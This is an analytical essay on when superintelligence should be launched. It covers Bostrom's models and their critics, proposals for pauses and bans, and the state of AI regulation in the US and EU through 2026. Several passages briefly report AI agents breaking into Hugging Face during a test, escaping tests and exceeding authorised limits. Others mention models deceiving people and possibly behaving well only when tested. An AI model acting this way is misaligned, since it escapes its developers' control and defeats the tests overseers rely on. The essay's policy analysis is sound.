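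All these waits depend on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. He chose 2.5% because a constant risk at that level gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, which is decades away for most people, so his model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

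With the corrected figure of 0.76% in the formula and safety improving by 10% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Bostrom's conclusion that waits should usually be modest is therefore much less secure than it appears from his tables.

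### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easiest problems. In one of his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% during a short first period, then 25%, then 5%, and finally 2%.

Three months at the first rate and a year at the second would cut a 20% risk to about 11%. Another year at 5% would remove only about half a percentage point. That is less than the risk of dying during that year, even at the actual death rate of 0.76%, so the argument for a short pause still holds in this case after the correction. In some of Bostrom's other scenarios, the third rate is 10%, which would remove more than one percentage point in the next year and justify a longer pause.

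This pattern also leads Bostrom to favour reaching AGI quickly, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a month of research on the finished system improves safety more than a month of research beforehand, it can be better to arrive early and spend some of the saved time on a pause. In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to speed up development enough to launch after 1.3 years.

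The advice assumes that people will control the system during the pause and be willing to stop. A faster race to AGI could make both less likely, because companies would have less time to secure their computers and governments would have less time to agree on rules. A system may also be dangerous before anyone decides to launch it, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Bostrom himself warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

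His final model adds safety tests. At first nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

By the first test, the average estimated risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower it to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%. The best policy is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance.

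Real tests could be less informative than this. If the most dangerous systems recognise a test and behave well in it, they might pass as often as safe ones. Bostrom also says tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. OpenAI did not act adequately on the warning signs it saw before the July attack.

### The old and the young, the rich and the poor

The best launch date varies widely from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. To show how much age matters, the table combines his waiting rule with the risks of death for US men at different ages, assuming that safety improves by 10% a year. The table is not from his paper.

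| Age | Yearly risk of death | Better to launch now than wait another year if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 60 | 1% | 8% |
| 80 | 5% | 33% |

A 40-year-old man and his 80-year-old father could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still have opposite interests. If the risk were 15%, the father would gain from an immediate launch and the son from waiting. Around half the world's people are younger than 32, so a majority would probably benefit from a longer delay than the average in Bostrom's model suggests.

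Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, would probably favour an earlier launch, though he does not commit himself to that view. One objection is that the old have already had a full life, so years beyond about seventy matter less. He replies that old age is unattractive today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which successful rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

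Old people would benefit from an early launch only if treatments reached them in time. In his models, Bostrom assumes that the risk of death falls as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. But if clinical trials and manufacturing took ten years, more than half of US men who were 80 at the launch would die before receiving any treatment.

Jones points out that extra consumption is worth much more to poor people, so they have more reason to gamble on rapid growth than rich people do. But poor people would gain little if only the rich could afford the treatments. Suppose 1% of people received 1,400 years and everyone else's lives stayed the same. The average would again be about 54 years and the threshold 25%, as with a 1% chance of a cure for everyone, but the other 99% would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

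### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

Critics object to what the 97% threshold implies. Bostrom says in a footnote that his measure of risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

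In an online discussion of the paper, he replied that it would be highly misleading to present the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

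This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk, but the objection also applies to his more complicated models, which can still favour launching at risks of 20% or 30%. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad. He notes that people who disagree would accept less risk.

Both models also leave out outcomes that are worse than extinction for the people who experience them. If a dictator used AI to control everyone permanently, living for 1,400 years could make their situation worse. Even a modest chance of this would lower the acceptable risk, although nobody has a good way to estimate that chance.

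### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although his earlier work helped to establish concern for the distant future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He has also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks its implications are worth knowing.

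A simple extension of his first model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity would last another 10,000 years at today's population size, and that a successful launch would give people now alive 1,400 years each and leave later lives unchanged. If every future year of life counted equally, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 12%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it would fall to about 0.1%.

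Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI reduces mortality, since later generations would live longer too. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, much lower discounting reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves mortality. In his model, births continue at the same rate, so longer lives also make every future generation larger. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept this result.

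The impersonal view supports delaying superintelligence more strongly than never building it. A century's delay would take up only 0.01% of a million-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. The argument is weaker if superintelligence could prevent extinction from other causes. If those causes had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the risk over a century of waiting would be about 10%.

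Bostrom and his critics disagree about which view best describes ordinary people. In the same online discussion, Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. His critics replied that people can favour those alive today and still care a great deal whether humanity survives. That seems right, so real preferences probably fall somewhere between the two views. Even a small weight on the future matters, because the future could be very long.

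### Consent and what people want

A company that launched superintelligence would be making the choice for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides for themselves whether to have the operation. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

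Defenders of an early launch could answer that delay also harms people without their consent, because some who would gladly have taken the risk will die waiting. That harm is real, but it is not equivalent to the harm of a failed launch. People who die of old age during a delay die as they would have anyway, while a failed launch would kill people who had decades left and had refused the risk.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He expects that people would find it absurd to accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. The available surveys give him some support. In Pew's 2013 poll, most Americans said they would not want treatments that let people live to 120, although the question involved no risk of extinction. Parents may also care more about their children's survival than about living centuries longer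 themselves.

Bostrom does consider concern for other people. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, so he thinks the effects roughly cancel out. This covers only concern for people already alive, and leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, or that the world should remain one people can understand.

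Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that a person-affecting view implies this. Bostrom's paper does say that its analysis supports no particular policy on its own. But readers are likely to remember the surgery analogy and the advice to move swiftly better than the qualifications, so Haggstrom's worry about how policymakers might use the paper is reasonable.

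### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy is most persuasive if there is no other treatment. Critics of the paper point out that ordinary medicine, or specialised AI that never becomes superintelligent, might also slow ageing. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

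He considers this unlikely to happen soon, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach the whole world. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the time AGI arrives, for example because of new weapons. But his main calculations leave out the chance that ageing research succeeds without superintelligence, so they overstate what people would lose by waiting.

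Even a moderate chance that researchers will find a treatment could matter for the young, because a 30-year-old has about fifty years to wait for one, while an 80-year-old probably has fewer than ten. The case for gambling on superintelligence is therefore strongest for people close to death, and much weaker for the majority who have time to see whether safer methods work.

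## From hopes and fears to arguments for binding regulation

Bostrom's models treat the launch of superintelligence as if someone could turn a dial to the best date. Bostrom acknowledges that no such dial exists, because several companies and governments influence the timing and they want different things. People who fear the outcome therefore often argue for binding regulation, meaning rules that a state can enforce by law or that states owe each other by treaty. Their argument usually has five steps:

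1. Some harm from advanced AI could be irreversible.
2. It could happen before anyone is certain of the danger.
3. Competition stops any single developer from holding back.
4. Voluntary promises give way under that competition.
5. The rules therefore have to be enforceable.

### Irreversible harm and late evidence

Extinction is irreversible, and a permanent loss of control is nearly so, but most of the harm AI has done so far is reversible. A hospital can restore its computers after a cyberattack, and a government can compensate people who lose their jobs. The argument therefore supports strict rules for systems that might cause irreversible harm much more strongly than for AI in general.

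Holding AI back could also do irreversible harm. AI might help prevent asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies, according to the essay in Persuasion. The essay also questions why governments should ban systems that could design a deadly virus if the same systems could design a universal vaccine. This is a strong objection to rules that would also stop useful systems, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence alone, unless only superintelligence could provide these protections.

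The claim that AI may cause harm before we are certain of the risks rests on the speed of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told New Humanist that society had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI. Geoffrey Hinton recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for the length of tasks AI can complete. If that pace continued and passing a law took a year, AI could complete tasks about 17 times as long by the end of that year. METR can no longer tell whether the trend is continuing, so this calculation only illustrates how much could change.

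Lawmakers who act quickly may also regulate the wrong thing. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the event that prompted it.

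### Why one company may not hold back alone

Suppose two companies each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The table shows one company's payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 1 |
| Company races | 10 | 5 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both were careful. A promise does not change these payoffs, but a fine of more than 4 for racing would make being careful the better choice in both columns.

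A fine has to be large enough to deter a company. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over a year, these maximums come to about $730 million and $7.3 billion. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might treat the smaller penalty as a cost of doing business.

Real companies have more options than the table shows. A company with a clear lead can use some of that lead to pause for safety work and still finish first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

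The table also assumes that a company benefits from winning the race even if it was careless. If both companies believed that racing would probably kill everyone, including their own staff, neither would expect to gain by it. But some leaders of AI companies seem to believe that their own superintelligence would be safe and a rival's would not, according to New Humanist. Elon Musk, for example, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and now says that his own company can be trusted to build superintelligence.

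### What voluntary promises have been worth

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that companies weaken their promises under competition, because the new condition depends on what rivals are doing as well as on how dangerous the model is.

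Later in the year, however, companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November the company had released version 6.2.

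These pauses presumably cost the companies money, so the companies do sometimes hold back. But the pauses came after incidents or worrying test results, and the companies themselves chose when to resume. That may be adequate for recoverable accidents, since engineers have made many technologies safer by stopping after a failure. It would not help if the first failure killed everyone or permanently removed people's control, which is the kind of danger Anthropic's original promise to stop beforehand was meant to address.

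The accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary too. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objects that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Different expectations lead to different rules

A law would succeed where voluntary promises fail only if regulators could recognise dangerous systems, companies could not escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and the rules prevented more harm than they caused. People who agree that promises are not enough still want very different laws, largely because they expect different things from AI.

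| Expectation | Rule it suggests |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | A worldwide ban |
| It might be safe, but nobody knows how to make it so | A prohibition until someone shows that it is safe |
| Progress is too fast for safety work to keep up | A slower pace |
| Tests can identify dangerous models | Government approval before release |
| AI causes harm in much the same ways as other technologies | Audits, incident reports and liability |

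Yudkowsky and Soares hold the first of these views. In Bostrom's summary, they want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it, and on research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, though Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has also called for an international treaty banning superintelligence.

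In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Hinton and Bengio. It proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. In surveys, estimates of extinction risk range from almost nothing to more than half, so scientists may not agree for decades. The short statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists had agreed.

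Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, according to the news agency ANI, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals cannot work unless competitors and governments join. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also calls for slower development. The *AI 2040* scenario, as described in Faster, Please!, goes much further and recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

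*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals for testing and approval: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, companies would need approval before releasing a model. This requirement would do less to reduce the danger inside a company, where staff can use a new model long before its release. It would also depend on tests that a model could not pass just by behaving well while being watched.

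An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants to make audits compulsory for all leading developers. Liability makes companies pay for harm they have caused. It works well for ordinary damage but badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion.

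### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders cited AI companies' own statements. He wrote that if their leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

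The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the main terms of the House version:

- The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department could change every year.
- During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.
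- People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded the threshold. The pause would therefore cover today's leading models. A ban on modifying them might also stop companies from correcting faults, unless the final text made an exception for safety work.

It is also unclear how capable a system must be for the permanent ban to apply. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include many versions of AGI. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans. Existing models have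 deceived people in tests, so a court could read that provision very broadly.

Even some people who want strict rules have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a much weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a government agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

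### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He argued that the hardest part of building systems smarter than people was probably already done (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*). He pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have found with Claude's help. Other mathematicians had not yet verified it.

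Wang warned that people might be unable to control AI that kept improving itself without limits. He said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and would probably have to act very differently from its "default path". His essay is evidence of what a senior executive believes, but even a correct mathematical proof is little evidence of whether people can control the system that found it.

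Members of Congress responded within hours. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings from AI companies lawmakers needed and said that regulation "can't wait until 2027". Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban, and also called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's essay but pointed out that Wang had not committed Meta to anything or asked governments to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated an agreement with China.

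The Democrats who want these measures will soon have more power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. But Trump opposes anything he thinks would hold the industry back. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing ways to slow AI down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

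### How both sides use the hope of longer lives

Bostrom's surgery analogy counts against temporary pauses as well as permanent bans, because people whom superintelligence could have cured would die during the delay.

Supporters of a ban reply that specialised medical AI could provide much of the benefit without the danger. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes the prospect of medical breakthroughs. The bill's computing limit partly supports his claim. ESM3, a large protein-design model that Hayes and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the limit. Scientists could apparently also keep using general models that companies had already released.

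How much patients would lose depends on which part of medical research is slow. In the earlier example of a drug that takes twelve years, making discovery instantaneous rather than ten times faster saved less than five extra months. If specialised AI can achieve most of that tenfold gain, superintelligence would bring each ordinary drug to patients only slightly sooner. But it might find treatments that specialised systems would never find, especially for something as complicated as ageing. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the case for accepting extra danger for the sake of longer lives depends heavily on it.

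The line between specialised and dangerous AI is not very clear either. A model that designs proteins well could help someone design a toxin. Another of the bill's warning signs is the ability to help design biological weapons, so the ban might cover some of the medical systems that Casar hopes to keep. Lawmakers could allow only approved laboratories to use such models, under supervision, but this would require more detailed rules than a simple ban.

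### Ways a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. A pause might come too early, so that people are unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might produce paperwork instead of safety. Research could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt. He also compares three kinds of pause:

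| Kind of pause | Main advantages | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company slows down | Needs no new authority and ends by itself | Very short if rivals are close behind |
| One government orders a halt | Lasts longer | Military exemptions, bureaucracy, and a halt that outlasts its purpose |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | Can cover military work and leaves fewer places to move to | Secret cheating, oppressive enforcement, or a permanent end to advanced AI |

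One danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, better algorithms and cheaper computing together cut the cost of training by a factor of about 4.5 each year. If companies stopped training larger models for two years while those rates held, the first training run after the pause could use about 20 times as much effective computing power for the same money. Such a sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid much of it by banning algorithm research too, but such a ban would be much harder to enforce.

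A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Officials who are neither old nor ill might postpone superintelligence year after year because each short delay does them little harm. Lawmakers could guard against this by giving the pause an expiry date, so that continuing it would require a new vote.

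Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the fourteen failures is, and a long list of possible failures is weak evidence that one will happen. Some are mainly reasons to design a pause better. Others, such as military competition, could happen without a pause. He also accepts that calls for a pause may do some good even if they fail, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

One of the failures on his list has already been partly tested. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies carried on and no catastrophe followed, which could have discredited later warnings. But by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a more measured pace, so the letter does not seem to have made the idea of slowing down unacceptable.

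### Enforcement that becomes oppressive

New Humanist warns that fear can lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and later regret it. It argues that laws on superintelligence should come from public debate, stay limited in scope, and be open to challenge and reversal.

A government could enforce a pause today without monitoring ordinary people, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. But if training became 4.5 times cheaper every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $54,000 in five years. Enforcing a ban would then mean monitoring small firms and perhaps individuals. A short pause on a few large companies therefore threatens liberty much less than a ban lasting decades. Costs would probably fall more slowly if a ban stopped most AI research, but nobody knows how much more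 slowly.

Leaving AI unregulated could also lead to oppression. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says the danger is "the technofascists" who control AI, not the software, and denies that superintelligence is coming. Governments can already use AI for mass surveillance. Someone who shares her view might want strict rules on how governments and companies use AI but care little about banning superintelligence.

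### Whether regulation would help China

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. If superintelligence gave one country lasting dominance, the other would lose a great deal by pausing. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry accept the idea of a pause but oppose a compulsory one in the United States without an international agreement.

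Rendall and colleagues answer that a race would be dangerous even for a country that expects to win. The United States might lose. Fear of falling behind could also make a country more willing to start a war, particularly if it thought its rival's AI would soon be able to find and destroy its nuclear weapons. And if companies cut back on safety to go faster, both countries could lose control of what they had built, and it would then matter little who finished first. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

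That judgement could become outdated quickly, and a country's intentions are hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A treaty limiting AI's capabilities would therefore be hard to verify. Limits on large data centres would be easier to check, because the centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirmed that their biggest centres were idle.

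The fear of helping China is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement and to be careful about a long pause by one country alone. But audits, incident reports and shutdown controls would slow American companies much less than a long pause would, so this fear is a weak reason to reject them.

### Whether rules would protect large companies

Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large firm can pay lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one. If an approval process costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $20 million one.

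A size threshold reduces this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Almost every start-up would be exempt, so the costs would fall mainly on established companies. But a new company could build a very dangerous model before earning any money from it, and the bill would not cover that model. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover it, but would also catch some harmless models.

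### Whether talk of superintelligence serves AI companies

Some critics suspect that companies talk about superintelligence because it brings them money and authority. In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds four habits in both:

- They disclaim the role of prophet while making prophecies.
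- They present AGI as the natural next stage of history.
- They admit risks, but within an optimistic story.
- They make their own companies seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses.

Altman and Amodei are competitors with reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the shared pattern comes partly from their companies' position. He acknowledges that imitation or market pressure may also explain some of it. Two essays are little evidence for a general pattern, and his method cannot show whether readers believed them.

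Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. She found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. Witnesses from technology companies promoted these ideas, and many senators repeated them.

Senators often dropped the qualifications that witnesses had given. Altman told them that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he did not think a pause would happen, though some experts had called for one. Leach argues that such beliefs make restrictive laws seem pointless before anyone has debated them.

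Her study shows how senators talked, but not whether the industry's witnesses caused their views. Those views also did not determine what the senators did later. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a related habit they call "glosslighting". Researchers and companies give an ordinary word a narrow technical meaning, benefit from its more impressive ordinary meaning, and retreat to the technical one when someone objects. "Alignment", for example, suggests harmony with human values but may only mean that a model scored well on some measure. LaCroix and colleagues say this encourages investment and misleads policymakers. They discuss AI vocabulary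 in general, but "superintelligence" can work the same way. Trump said he preferred it because "artificial" makes AI sound fake, and a listener may not realise that the word now includes chatbots on sale today.

None of this shows that the predictions are false, because a company can profit from saying something true. Many people who make similar claims have no company to promote. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Senate that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and has compared the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Warnings can also hurt the companies that make them, as when Sanders used their admissions to argue for a ban.

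The charge is more persuasive when it concerns AI companies' authority. If only these companies can examine the most capable systems, governments have to rely on them to say how dangerous those systems are and what rules would be practical. This is a reason to give independent evaluators access to the systems and publish their findings, whether the companies are exaggerating the danger or hiding it.

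### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Another complaint, mentioned in New Humanist, is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as job losses, discrimination and environmental damage. Leach makes a similar criticism of the promise of future benefits, which she thinks led senators to overlook people AI was already harming.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In all the groups, people remained more concerned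 about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines. It also cannot show what happens in institutions, where time and money are limited. A Senate committee cannot use the same afternoon for hearings on superintelligence and on discrimination by hiring software, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. To find out whether warnings of extinction draw resources away from other harms, researchers would have to compare how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after those warnings became common.

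Requiring companies to report serious incidents and let outsiders inspect their systems would help with both kinds of harm, because regulators could learn about discrimination and fraud as well as about agents that escape from tests. Other rules, such as a treaty banning superintelligence or limits on biased hiring software, would address one kind of harm but do little or nothing about the other, so lawmakers worried about both would need to pass more than one law.

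## Which fears existing laws address

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several US states had binding rules on advanced AI, but Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most capable models. The table shows what six laws require in response to five fears. "Misuse" means weapons and cyberattacks, and a dash means the law has no specific rule.

| Law | Loss of control | Misuse | Jobs | Companionship | Concentrated power |
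|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The same duties | Fairness rules for AI in hiring, from December 2027 | Ban on harmful manipulation | Ban on social scoring |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports | The same duties | – | – | – |
| California SB 243 | – | – | – | Suicide prevention, reminders for minors | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plan, incident reports | The same duties | – | – | – |
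| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits | Independent audits | – | – | – |
| China's rules on human-like AI | – | – | – | Limits on emotional dependence | – |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold as in Sanders and Casar's bill. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open licence.

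A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. It names four risks that companies should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or about eleven days' sales.

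The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about security and outside testing of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had affected Europe.

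The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but officials still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This seriously weakens any law that relies on incident reports, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

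KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies had replied by 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

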